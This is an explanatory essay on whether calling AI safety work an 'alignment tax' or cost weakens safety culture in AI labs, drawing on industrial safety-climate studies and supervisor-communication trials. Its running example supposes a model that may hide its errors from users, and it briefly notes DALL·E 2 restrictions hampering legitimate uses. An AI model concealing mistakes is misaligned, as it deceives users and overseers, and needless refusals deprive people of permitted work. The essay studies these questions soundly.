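# Does framing safety as a cost to capability erode safety culture inside AI labs?

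## What does it mean to frame safety as a cost, and how could that affect a lab?

AI developers often describe safety work as taking away from capability. It uses researchers' time and computing power, can delay a release, and sometimes makes a model worse at tasks that customers pay for. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, call this loss an alignment tax. The term began as a label for a technical quantity, but people who keep hearing that safety is a cost may come to treat it as less important than the work it slows down. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens inside an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from factories and other hazardous workplaces, where psychologists have studied for decades how staff judge their employer's real priorities.

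Suppose a team plans to release a model on Friday, and a researcher asks for two more weeks to run another alignment test because an earlier one left it unclear whether the model conceals its mistakes from users. The manager could describe the test to the team as a cost that sets the launch back two weeks, and ask them to decide whether they can accept the delay. Or the manager could describe it as part of finishing the model, since a model that might hide its errors isn't done, and ask what the test needs and which other work can move to make room. The test and the delay are the same either way, and the team might even reach the same decision.

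Cost framing means describing safety mainly as something that subtracts from capability or speed, such as calling the test a two-week setback. Joint framing means treating safety and output as parts of one job that the team has to do well together, so the test is described as part of finishing the model.

Labs do face decisions of this kind. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety. The "bar" in that headline is closer to joint framing, since a finished product is expected to meet it. But this was the company's public wording, and its managers may have described the decision quite differently to the engineers whose launch was cancelled.

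### Safety culture and safety climate

An organisation's safety culture is the lasting shared values and habits that shape how it handles hazards. Official definitions add that safety should take priority when it conflicts with other goals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* describes a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". Morrow and Coplen (2017) reviewed definitions from many industries in *Safety Culture*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, and reached a similar conclusion, that organisations with a strong safety culture consistently choose safety even when cutting corners could improve performance.

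Both definitions assume that safety competes with other goals, so a lab can have a strong safety culture and still admit that a test delays work by two weeks. A manager who never admitted such delays would have trouble showing which goal came first. Morrow and Coplen also give some support to joint framing, because they describe many ingredients of a strong safety culture, such as open communication and trust, as ordinary good business practice.

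Safety climate is easier to observe than safety culture. It is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with other goals, and researchers usually measure it by survey. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) describes climate as the surface of the culture at a given moment, and culture as the underlying assumptions, which are harder to put into words. It adds that researchers often confuse the two, and that many studies of "culture" use climate surveys. This matters for any claim that a way of talking *erodes* safety culture, because a survey can detect a change in climate within months but might miss the erosion of underlying assumptions, which would take longer.

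Recent writing on AI governance borrows these ideas but disagrees somewhat about how much leaders' words can do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) traces every aspect of risk culture back to the "tone at the top", meaning what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. It argues that culture affects which safety actions people can take, understand and see as legitimate. In the case of the Friday launch, culture would affect whether people see a researcher's request for two more weeks as a normal part of the job or as making trouble. If that is right, changing a phrase will not reliably produce a given result, though phrases could still help form the norm.

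### How employees work out what comes first

The psychologist Dov Zohar, who defined safety climate in 1980, has developed the most useful account of how such perceptions arise. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) starts from the observation that employees face many policies, procedures and practices, some of which contradict each other. Employees want to know, as Zohar and Luria put it, "How important is it to act safely around here?", but they can't work out the employer's priorities from a single rule. So they look for patterns, and the simplest one to look for is which goal takes priority when two conflict. They infer from this what the organisation is likely to reward, and act accordingly.

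A company's stated policy is weak evidence of how it ranks safety against production, since nearly every company says that safety comes first. A supervisor's behaviour when production is late is much stronger evidence. Zohar and Luria give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever output falls behind schedule. The procedures officially remain in force, but the workers learn that speed matters more than following them. In earlier work with army units, Zohar and Luria had found that how often a commander chose safety when it conflicted with the mission predicted how high a priority the soldiers thought safety was. The consistency of the commander's choices predicted how much the soldiers agreed with one another about that priority.

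In this account, the immediate supervisor is particularly influential. Supervisors praise and criticize daily, whereas pay reviews come once a year, and people give more weight to frequent, prompt consequences. Two teams in one company can therefore have different safety climates under identical policies. In an AI lab, a research lead's reaction to the request for two more weeks could matter more to the people in the room than the safety framework on the company's website.

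This theory doesn't settle whether framing matters. If employees discount official statements and watch what happens, a manager's choice of words might have little effect. But much of what they watch is how managers talk. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, argue that supervisors convey what they expect mainly through everyday conversation, and that employees use these conversations to check whether a declared priority is genuine. On this view, remarks that a manager repeats every week when safety and capability really do conflict could have a considerable effect, while a speech at an all-hands meeting would have little. The effect depends on the message employees take away, which may differ from what the manager meant.

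Zohar and Polachek also describe a contrast similar to the one between cost framing and joint framing. In a "separated" exchange, the supervisor talks about production or cutting costs and adds a general reminder to work safely. In an "integrated" exchange, the supervisor discusses each goal in the context of the other, for instance by naming the safety rule that applies to the production problem at hand. Integrated talk is close to joint framing, but separated talk matches cost framing less closely, because a manager who says that a test will cost two weeks has at least brought safety into the discussion of the schedule. Zohar and Polachek even recommend that supervisors stress compliance with safety rules when it slows production or makes it more expensive, which is hard to do without mentioning the cost. So the harm, if there is any, may come from the suggestion that safety is the item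 to cut, which usually follows the mention of its cost.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some writers call a safety tax, is the extra cost, in performance, money or time, of an aligned AI system compared with an equally capable unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers post, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. The entry also cautions that the word "tax" can misleadingly suggest a payment of money, when the cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance.

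According to Wiktionary, the term "alignment tax" comes from a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave at a conference in August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk is often dated to 2020, when it appeared on the EA Forum. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He said that developers and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can find alignment methods that reduce it.

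The term soon entered the labs' own papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it as a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. To test this, they gave models of different sizes a long prompt that showed an assistant being polite, helpful and accurate. On two coding tests, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest models better. They headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", and alignment work that makes a system more useful is now usually called an alignment bonus, or negative alignment tax. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The paper gave the practical reason for caring about the tax, warning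 that developers might not adopt a technique with a high one.

The people who spread the term were writing for other researchers and wanted more alignment work to be used. They weren't suggesting that managers use the term with staff. Any harm the phrase does to a lab's safety culture would be a side effect of its spread from technical papers into discussions of schedules and budgets.

Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023, when Leike was leading alignment work at OpenAI, divided the cost by what the developer gives up:

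- A **performance tax** is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Competitors with fewer restrictions saw wider adoption, although Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too.
- A **development tax** is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3.
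- A **time-to-deployment tax** is the time that passes between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to get a fairly good model in three.

Leike also proposed expressing a performance tax as extra computation. If an aligned model can match the unaligned one only by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer, it needs twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

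The test before the Friday launch takes up researchers' hours (a development tax) and delays the launch by two weeks (a time-to-deployment tax). It carries a performance tax only if it reveals a fault whose repair weakens the model. Of the three, the delay seems most likely to affect safety climate, because it puts safety and speed in visible conflict, and according to Zohar employees draw their conclusions from such conflicts. Most staff would probably not notice a small drop on a benchmark.

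### The trade-off, the incentives and the words

Arguments about the alignment tax tend to run together the trade-off itself, the incentives around it and the language people use for it.

The test takes two weeks whatever anyone calls it, so the trade-off is a fact about the work. Researchers disagree on the technical question of how often such trade-offs arise and how large they are. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject includes both *Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI* and *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*. On the pessimistic side, Yudkowsky argues in *aligning adds time* that a reasonably careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that is less. Yudkowsky compares this to rocketry, where "most of the cost of a rocket is having the rocket not explode". The comparison combines cost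 framing and joint framing, because it treats safety as an expense but also as something nobody would want a rocket without.

Incentives are what people stand to gain or lose by accepting the trade-off. A two-week delay hurts a team whose bonuses depend on Friday's launch, or whose competitor is about to release something similar, but the same delay may look worthwhile if the company promotes people who find faults before release. Leike points out that incentives against alignment exist even without competitors, because every day of delay loses revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model.

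How a lab talks about safety can differ from what it rewards and what it does. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health from the International Labour Organization, describes companies that declare safety a key value and then set up measures and rewards that promote the opposite. A lab could likewise tell staff that safety is part of the product while paying them by launch date. It could also say that a safety test will take two weeks and cost several million dollars, and still run it.

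Keeping the three apart also matters for interpreting the evidence. A lab under heavy commercial pressure will probably describe safety as a cost more often and skip more tests. Comparing labs would therefore show a correlation between the two even if the wording had no effect. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the delay and the rewards the same.

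### A chain of three claims

The suspicion that framing safety as a cost erodes safety culture in AI labs is correct only if three claims are all true.

For the framing to erode safety culture, staff who regularly hear safety described as a cost must come to see it as a lower priority than they otherwise would. Zohar's theory makes this plausible, at least for everyday talk from a direct manager, but experimental evidence is scarce. Zohar and Polachek searched the main research databases for peer-reviewed studies of attempts to change a safety climate and found none, so they ran their own trial.

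**Perceived priority changes behaviour.** People who believe that safety ranks low must then act less safely, by skipping a check or keeping a doubt to themselves. There is much more evidence for this claim, including surveys of work-safety tension, the belief that working safely conflicts with getting the job done. Zohar and Polachek cite several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and conclude that safety climate relates to injuries and safe conduct at least as strongly as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. Most of these studies are correlational, though, and accidents can lower employees' opinion of how seriously their company takes safety.

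Both of these hold in AI labs, though the argument rests on an uneven analogy with industrial work. A machine operator who skips a precaution risks losing a finger, while an engineer who skips an alignment test mostly puts other people at risk and may never learn whether it mattered. Other differences could make a manager's influence stronger in a lab. Zohar and Luria found that supervisors have more room to set their own priorities where work is less routine and formal procedures cover less of it, and frontier AI research is not routine.

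Three views dispute either the importance of framing or the idea that labs should stop calling safety a cost. The first is that incentives damage safety culture and language only reflects the damage, so a lab that changed its wording but kept its launch bonuses would see no benefit. The second is that the trade-off is real and managers should state it plainly, because staff who are told that safety requires no sacrifice will be unprepared when it requires a large one. The third is that claiming safety benefits the lab encourages safetywashing, the presentation of ordinary capability progress as safety progress, and leaves little reason to do safety work without such benefits.

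## What happens when workers believe that safety and output conflict?

Workers who feel more work-safety tension, the sense that safety gets in the way of the job, also tend to report behaving less safely. If framing safety as a cost erodes safety in an AI lab, it presumably does so by encouraging this feeling, so research on the feeling's effects is the closest available test of the danger. Almost all of that research, however, consists of surveys, which can show that the feeling and unsafe behaviour are correlated but can't show that one causes the other.

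If the belief that safety and output conflict itself makes people careless, a manager who keeps describing tests as setbacks is doing harm. But engineers may hold the belief because their deadlines leave no time for tests, and then better wording would change very little.

### A survey of railway mechanics

Morrow, McGonagle and colleagues (2009) surveyed maintenance workers at a large North American railway for *Relationships Between Psychological Safety Climate Facets and Safety Behavior*. Mechanics there regularly crawl under rail cars that hang inches above their heads. Of the 635 workers invited, 421 returned the anonymous questionnaire, and about two thirds had been with the railway for more than twenty years.

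The researchers divided safety climate into three facets. Management safety was how much workers thought their managers valued safety, measured with statements such as "Our management acts quickly to correct safety issues". Coworker safety was how much they thought their colleagues valued it, for instance whether people who work safely make sure that others appreciate it. For work-safety tension, workers rated statements about whether, for example, their job duties often interfered with their ability to act as safely as they would like. They also reported, on a scale from "never" to "more than once a week", how often they had done six unsafe things, such as working without fall protection where they might fall.

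All three facets correlated with unsafe behaviour in the expected direction. The correlation was strongest for tension, at .38, compared with −.25 for management safety and −.17 for coworker safety. (A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means they move in perfect step.) Suppose the workers were split in half by how much conflict they feel, and again by how unsafely they behave. If the answers followed bell curves, about 62 of every 100 workers in the high-conflict half would also be in the half with more unsafe behaviour, and the other 38 would not. With no relationship, the split would be 50 and 50.

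The facets overlap, because workers who think well of management on safety also tend to think well of their colleagues. This makes it hard to say how much each facet contributes. Morrow and colleagues therefore used dominance analysis, which averages how much each facet adds to a prediction across every combination with the others. Tension alone explained 15.5% of the variation in unsafe behaviour, and adding it to a model that already contained the other two facets raised the total by 11 percentage points, to 17.6%. Averaged across all combinations, tension contributed 73% of the explained variation, management safety 19% and coworker safety 8%. In more than 99% of 1,000 random resamples of the data, tension contributed more than each of the other facets.

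The three facets together explained less than a fifth of the variation in unsafe behaviour between workers. The 73% is tension's share of that explained variation, not of all unsafe behaviour.

The ranking still surprised the researchers, who had predicted that management safety would come first. They suggested that when a job doesn't allow safe working, employees may think their managers' talk about safety is insincere, or that managers mean well but don't understand what it takes to get the work done. Both explanations fit Zohar's theory that people judge priorities by what happens when goals conflict. They are also discouraging for a lab that hopes to improve its safety climate by changing its vocabulary, since in each case the demands of the job outweigh what managers say.

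The survey also leaves out two things that matter for AI labs. Its tension statements cover the pace and demands of the work but not how managers describe safety, so workers could score high even if no one framed safety as a cost. The researchers dropped a fourth facet, incentives, because experts at the railway judged that it didn't apply to these workers. The results therefore can't show whether perceived conflict matters more or less than an incentive such as a launch bonus.

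Tension is not the strongest predictor in every study. Morrow and colleagues cite a study of nurses in which management's attitude was more closely linked to injuries and errors than conflict with job duties was. But they also cite a study of people who drive for work in which safety rules, which they count as an aspect of tension, predicted behaviour better than management commitment did.

### Following rules and speaking up

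The railway survey measured whether people broke safety rules, but a lab also depends on staff doing things that no rule requires, such as asking for two more weeks, as the researcher does in the Friday example.

Stride, Turner and Hershcovis (2013), in *Negative safety events as correlates of work-safety tension*, surveyed 316 front-line supervisors at a British rail maintenance company and split the tension between work and safety into two parts. "Barriers to safety compliance" are conflicts between production and following the safety rules, and "barriers to safety participation" are conflicts between production and finding safer ways to work. Supervisors who had suffered more injuries reported more barriers to compliance, while those who had more often seen other people work unsafely reported more barriers to participation.

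An engineer in a lab might have time for every required test and still feel that suggesting another would annoy everyone. A survey that covered only required tests would miss this. Stride and colleagues also reversed the usual explanation by treating injuries and unsafe work as possible sources of tension instead of its results. They reasoned that employees may see such events as a sign of how far the company puts production ahead of safety.

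Raising a concern with a manager is perhaps the behaviour that matters most in a lab. Kath, Marks and Ranney examined what correlates with it in *Safety Climate Dimensions, Leader-Member Exchange, and Organizational Support*, using survey answers from 548 workers at Canadian Pacific Railway. Morrow and colleagues studied the same company, and both papers came out of one larger survey project, so they are not independent evidence. Kath and colleagues compared five possible predictors of how workers rated statements such as "I feel comfortable discussing safety issues with my supervisor(s)".

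Management's attitude to safety mattered most to how comfortable people felt. On its own, it accounted for 39% of the variation, compared with 35% for the quality of the worker's relationship with the supervisor and 23% for job demands that interfere with safety. The paper's abstract ranks job demands second, but the detailed results put them third. The workers' belief that the organisation cared about them, and pressure from colleagues to work safely, mattered much less.

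This ranking is not very secure. Workers who thought well of management's attitude usually also got on with their supervisor, so the two predictors explain much of the same variation. Management's attitude, the relationship with the supervisor and job demands each contributed between 4 and 5 percentage points when the researchers added that predictor last, after the other four. Job demands contributed very slightly more than the other two.

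Kath and colleagues also reported the odd result that workers who felt more tension were more comfortable raising concerns. They suggested that such workers have more to discuss with their supervisors. A simpler explanation is that the researchers misread their own scale. They had reversed the scoring of the negatively worded statements, five of the six, so a high score seems to mean less tension. The scores support this reading, because they rose with workers' opinion of management, whereas in the survey by Morrow and colleagues tension fell as that opinion rose. If so, people speak up more easily when they feel less conflict between safety and the job, which is unsurprising.

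The two railway papers suggest that perceived conflict matters most for whether people cut corners, while managers matter more for whether people speak up. If so, a manager's words could count for more in a lab, where much of safety depends on someone mentioning a doubt. But Kath and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to workplaces such as offices, where people don't face life-or-death hazards every day.

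### The size of the links across many workplaces

A single railway could be unusual, but *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies from many industries. Safety performance, which includes obeying safety rules and voluntary acts such as helping colleagues or reporting problems, had a correlation of .49 with individuals' views of the safety climate and .51 with the shared views of groups. Both are near .5, the usual dividing line between moderate and strong correlations. At .49, about two thirds of the people with a better-than-average view of the climate would also behave more safely than average.

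These figures are larger than the raw ones because they include a correction for the imprecision of questionnaires. The raw average for individuals was .39, about the same as the .38 that Morrow and colleagues found for tension alone.

Safety climate was somewhat more closely linked to voluntary safety behaviour (.59) than to obeying rules (.48), although the margins of error overlap. If the difference is real, a poor climate in a lab would discourage people from proposing extra tests more than it would lead them to skip required ones.

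The links with accidents were weaker, at −.14 for individuals and −.39 for groups. That makes sense, since accidents are rare and luck plays a large part in them. For example, a worker can skip fall protection for years without falling.

Christian and colleagues also examined work pressure, and their result fits poorly with the railway survey. They define work pressure as the extent to which workload overwhelms a person's ability to work safely, which is very close to work-safety tension. Yet its correlation with individual safety performance was only −.14, the weakest of the seven components of climate they could test. The correlation for management commitment was .40. For groups, the correlation between work pressure and safety performance was −.35, but only three studies contributed to that figure.

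The definitions may account for some of this. The work-pressure category includes measures of workload and of having too many roles, and a busy person doesn't necessarily feel that work conflicts with safety. An engineer can work long hours on a release without seeing testing as a nuisance. Still, the meta-analytic result draws on twelve samples and about 7,000 workers, while Morrow and colleagues studied one company, so it would be unwise to assume that perceived conflict is the most important part of safety climate in general.

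He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, pooled 136 studies covering 38 conditions that might shape how employees see safety. The quality of working relationships, with supervisors and within teams, had a correlation of .70 with individuals' view of the safety climate. The correlation was .58 for the general atmosphere of the organisation and .48 for leadership. Job demands had a weak correlation of −.23. At that size, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average demands would have a worse-than-average view of the climate, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

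This is at most indirect evidence that talk matters. Relationships with supervisors consist largely of talk, but the pooled studies measured whether people trust and support one another, not how managers describe the cost of safety. A manager on excellent terms with the team could still call every test a setback. He et al. also caution that most of their studies measured the antecedents and the climate at the same time, so the results can't show what causes what. People who feel that their employer looks after them may simply get on better with their supervisors.

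### Which comes first?

An employee who sees a colleague get hurt has good reason to think less of the company's commitment to safety, so injuries could worsen the safety climate. This would be reverse causation, since researchers usually assume that a poor safety climate leads to unsafe behaviour, which then leads to injuries.

The design of many studies makes it hard to tell whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or injuries worsen the climate. Researchers ask employees about the current climate and about their injuries over, say, the past year, then report that climate predicts injuries, although the injuries came first. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues sorted the existing studies by which of the two was measured first. For groups of workers, the correlation was −.29 between injuries and later climate and −.24 between climate and later injuries.

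Injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted injuries. The difference is too small to mean much, since the margins of error overlap and each figure comes from only ten or eleven sets of results. More importantly, the evidence that injuries predict climate is about as strong as the evidence that climate predicts injuries, the direction most researchers had assumed.

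The gap in the evidence is much wider for individuals. Beus and colleagues found 32 sets of results, covering about 16,000 people, that linked a person's past injuries to their current view of the safety climate. They found only one study that measured a person's view first and counted injuries afterwards, and it had 49 workers. The worry about cost framing is that a person's beliefs change what they do next, and there was almost no evidence on whether this happens, at least for injuries.

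There is some evidence that workers' views of management affect injuries more than injuries affect those views. Groups that thought management was committed to safety later had fewer injuries, with a correlation of −.30, which was stronger than the link from injuries to later opinions of management (−.22). But the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Understaffing at a depot, for example, could cause both a poor safety climate in spring and more injuries in autumn.

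Beus and colleagues identified another problem that is directly relevant to the tension between safety and output. Some safety climate questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, but a job can be dangerous even when the climate is good, as firefighting is in a careful fire service. Answers about danger were more closely linked to past injuries than climate as a whole was, so including them made climate look more important than it was.

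Morrow and colleagues' idea of tension includes the belief that risk and accidents are a normal part of the job, so it may have the same flaw. A mechanic who often works at height has more chances to skip fall protection than one who stays on the ground, and may also be more likely to say the job conflicts with safety. The two answers would then be correlated because of the kind of work the mechanic does.

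The equivalent in an AI lab would be an engineer on a product team, who has more tests to skip and more reason to feel rushed than a colleague doing long-term research. Comparing the two would overstate the effect of believing that safety and output conflict.

### When both answers come from the same person

In the survey by Morrow and colleagues, each worker reported both the tension and the unsafe behaviour on the same form, in one sitting. This can make answers correlate even when the things they describe are unrelated, a problem known as common method bias. For example, a worker in a bad mood might give gloomy answers throughout, while one who wants to look good might deny both breaking rules and feeling any tension.

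People also like their answers to be consistent. A mechanic who has just admitted to working without fall protection several times this month might prefer to blame the job. An engineer who skipped a test could likewise say on a survey that the schedule left no choice, and might come to believe it.

Tension is probably more exposed to this than the other facets. A worker who says the job stops them from acting as safely as they would like has almost admitted to acting unsafely, whereas the statement about management correcting safety issues quickly doesn't describe the worker's own conduct. Part of tension's lead over the other facets could therefore come from the wording of the questions.

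Morrow and colleagues gave several reasons to think the problem was limited. If bias had pushed all the answers in the same direction, nearly all of them should have correlated strongly, but some pairs of attitudes were almost unrelated. They also tested whether a single factor lay behind all the answers and found four, matching the four things they meant to measure. Finally, they noted that an earlier meta-analysis had found a similar overall link between climate and behaviour. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because studies that share a bias tend to agree. In the data that Christian and colleagues gathered on individuals' views of climate, 92% of the safety outcomes were self-reported by workers.

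However, bias can't explain everything. For groups, Christian and colleagues relied mostly on company records and outside observers, and groups with a better climate still had clearly fewer accidents, so safety climate does seem to be linked to actual accidents. It is much less certain that this holds for tension in particular, or that the link is as large as the self-reports suggest.

### When the belief is simply correct

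Workers may believe that safety and output conflict because the two do conflict where they work. Critics of cost framing tend to treat this belief as a mistake that managers create by talking carelessly and could correct by talking better. But if a railway gives its mechanics an hour for a repair that takes ninety minutes to do safely, they are right to see a conflict, and they will probably also cut corners. The schedule would cause both the belief and the behaviour, and the belief might have no effect of its own.

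Persuading those mechanics that safety and output go together wouldn't give them the missing half hour. It could make things worse, because a worker who no longer notices the conflict has less reason to complain about the schedule. The same goes for the engineers preparing the Friday launch. If the test takes two weeks and the date can't move, an engineer who reports a conflict between safety and speed is giving the manager useful information.

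The recommendations from the railway research mostly treat the conflict as real. Morrow and colleagues advised employers to consult workers about safety problems and let them help redesign their jobs. In *Unpacking the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Behavior*, a presentation of the results, Morrow, McGonagle and colleagues (2010) also told employers to check whether their performance expectations were compatible with safe working. These recommendations would change the work and what managers hear from their staff more than what managers say. Pressure to deliver exists in an organisation regardless of what anyone believes about it.

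The belief that safety and output conflict can affect how people behave even when it is accurate. Of two engineers facing the same impossible deadline, the one who has heard for months that tests slow the team down might give up on testing sooner, while the other asks for a later deadline. Kath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which employees with heavier job demands were less likely to see safety as part of their role. Perhaps the way managers talk about a conflict affects whether people regard safety as their own responsibility or as somebody else's demand on their time. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these surveys tested it.

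The studies do support treating workers' belief that safety and output conflict as a warning sign. A lab could ask its staff whether their work interferes with testing models as carefully as they would like, and compare the answers across teams and over time. If agreement rose sharply in one team before a release, managers would have good reason to investigate, whether the cause was the deadline, the bonuses or the way the team lead talks. Only an experiment could show whether the way leaders talk has an effect of its own, and Zohar and Polachek's trial with supervisors is the closest anyone has come to one.

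## Does changing what leaders say about safety change what people do?

Sometimes it does, at least in factories. When researchers showed supervisors how their everyday conversations came across to workers, the supervisors talked more about safety. Their teams then rated safety as a higher priority and worked in less hazardous conditions. But the supervisors may also have changed how they acted, and no one in these trials was told that safety is a cost.

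Experiments can show whether changing what leaders say changes what people do, which surveys of perceived conflict can't. If researchers choose at random which supervisors take part in the programme, later differences between the teams should come from the programme or from chance, not from some teams having had easier schedules all along.

### A trial in a metalworking factory

Zohar and Polachek ran their trial at a company that builds steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. The company had 364 production workers in 26 teams, each with its own supervisor. Thirteen randomly chosen supervisors received feedback on how they talked to their workers, and the other thirteen received none until the trial ended. One supervisor picked for feedback refused because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved him to the control group and drew a replacement.

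The manufacturing manager first met with all 26 supervisors and announced a project to help them give safety more weight in daily conversation, so the control group also knew that management wanted more talk about safety.

To produce the feedback, research assistants phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times of the working day and asked about their most recent conversation with the supervisor. A checklist had two items each on safety, speed and teamwork. Workers rated how important each matter had seemed to the supervisor, from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high), and the team's averages became three bars on a graph.

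Each supervisor in the feedback group then had a 30 to 45 minute session with a graduate student, who explained the graph and pointed out that workers may hear something different from what a supervisor means. The supervisor chose a target for each bar, without advice on what it should be. Six weeks later the researchers repeated the process with new phone calls and a second session. The whole programme took 12 weeks. The second round of calls came before the second session, so it measured what had changed after only one session.

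### How the checklist scored a message

Zohar and Polachek hoped that supervisors would start to discuss safety and productivity together, but their checklist had no score for this because workers rated safety and speed separately. The table below shows how a worker who is about to lift a heavy load might rate three remarks. The first two are sample messages from Zohar's 2014 slides on the trial, *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement*. I made up the third remark and all the ratings.

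| Supervisor's remark | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| "This job must be completed on time." | 1 | 3 |
| "Take a break if you're tired." | 3 | 1 |
| "The truck comes at four. Use all three cables for the lift, and tell me if that makes us late." | 3 | 3 |

The supervisors' average safety score rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and their average speed score fell from 2.27 to 1.41. In the control group, safety rose only from 1.68 to 1.89 and speed hardly changed. If the supervisors had moved from remarks about speed alone to remarks about both speed and safety, their speed scores would have stayed high while their safety scores rose. An average of 1.41 means that at most about a fifth of the workers gave speed the top score.

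So most supervisors seem to have talked less about speed rather than combining it with safety. Remarks that combined the two could explain part of the drop because, as Zohar and Polachek had predicted, a deadline may sound less pressing when it comes with a safety rule. Even so, the trial is better evidence for talking more about safety and less about deadlines than for joint framing. A lab copying the trial would have to ask its managers to mention the launch date less often, which is a bigger request than asking them to describe tests differently.

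Another problem is that the published teamwork ratings start at 0.77, although the lowest possible answer was 1, so either the figures or the description of the scale must be wrong.

### What changed in the teams

Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before and after the programme, and 313 completed both. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which teams had received feedback, inspected every team's work area at about the same times.

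| Outcome | Feedback teams | Control teams | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Self-reported safety behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92 to 3.44 | 2.67 to 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Safety inspection (1–10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

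The effect on safety climate was large enough to move a worker with an average opinion of the supervisor's commitment to safety above roughly three quarters of their colleagues' original scores. The effect on workers' self-reported behaviour was much smaller, and would move an average worker above about 61% of colleagues. Behaviour also improved in the control group, by nearly half as much as in the feedback group. Zohar and Polachek suspect that the announcement and the phone calls were enough to make those workers more careful.

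The inspections are the most persuasive result because they don't depend on what workers say about themselves. The consultants scored only hazards that the teams could control, such as how they handled materials and whether they used protective equipment. Still, the trial covered one factory with 26 supervisors. The researchers planned to return a year later but had to cancel because the company changed hands, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted. This is a serious gap because a safety culture is supposed to persist.

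### When managers back the message

Zohar and Polachek missed at least one earlier trial in their search, Zohar's *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), which was published in the same journal. In that trial, Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. Their section managers saw the same figures and used them to tell the supervisors that safety was a high priority. Safety climate and earplug use improved and minor injuries fell, while the control groups showed no increase in conversations about safety.

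*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of supervisors' conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. But the supervisors had learned both how they sounded to their workers and that their own boss was keeping count, and either could have caused the change. The later factory trial separates the two better, because the researchers kept each supervisor's feedback private and the teams still improved.

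Zohar and Luria tried to get supervisors to talk about safety more often at an oil refinery, a bakery-products plant and a dairy. Every two weeks, section managers told supervisors how they ranked against one another on safety conversations, expressed approval or disapproval, and set new goals. Supervisors got as much credit for a conversation about both safety and production as for one about safety alone. In the refining section of the oil plant, the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35% to 70%, and the share of unsafe behaviour that observers recorded fell from about 20% to almost nothing. The three studies had no control groups and compared each plant only with its own past, although the improvements were large and closely followed the changes in conversation.

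The results at the dairy were weaker. Safety came up in 15% of conversations at the start and in nearly 50% by the end, but observers still recorded unsafe behaviour about 30% of the time. The most persistent unsafe habit was jamming doors open, at 40%. To keep a door shut, a forklift driver had to stop, open it, drive through, stop again and close it, many times a day. Zohar and Luria concluded that this habit changed least because the safe alternative took the most time and effort.

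An alignment test that delays a launch by two weeks is more like those doors than like earplugs. If the dairy is any guide, encouraging talk from managers will help least with the most burdensome safety work, which is also the work people are most likely to describe as a tax. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one habit in one plant, and the dairy's management had also put less pressure on its supervisors than the other companies had.

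### Smaller effects in health care and construction

Hospitals and care homes may resemble an AI lab more than a factory does, because much of their work depends on professional judgement. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) tested a six-month programme on the safety of staff, not patients, in five Dutch health care organisations. Senior managers met employees to talk about safety, supervisors attended three half-day leadership courses, and teams discussed their safety habits online and then in person. Four organisations let the researchers assign teams at random, while the fifth asked supervisors whether they wanted to take part.

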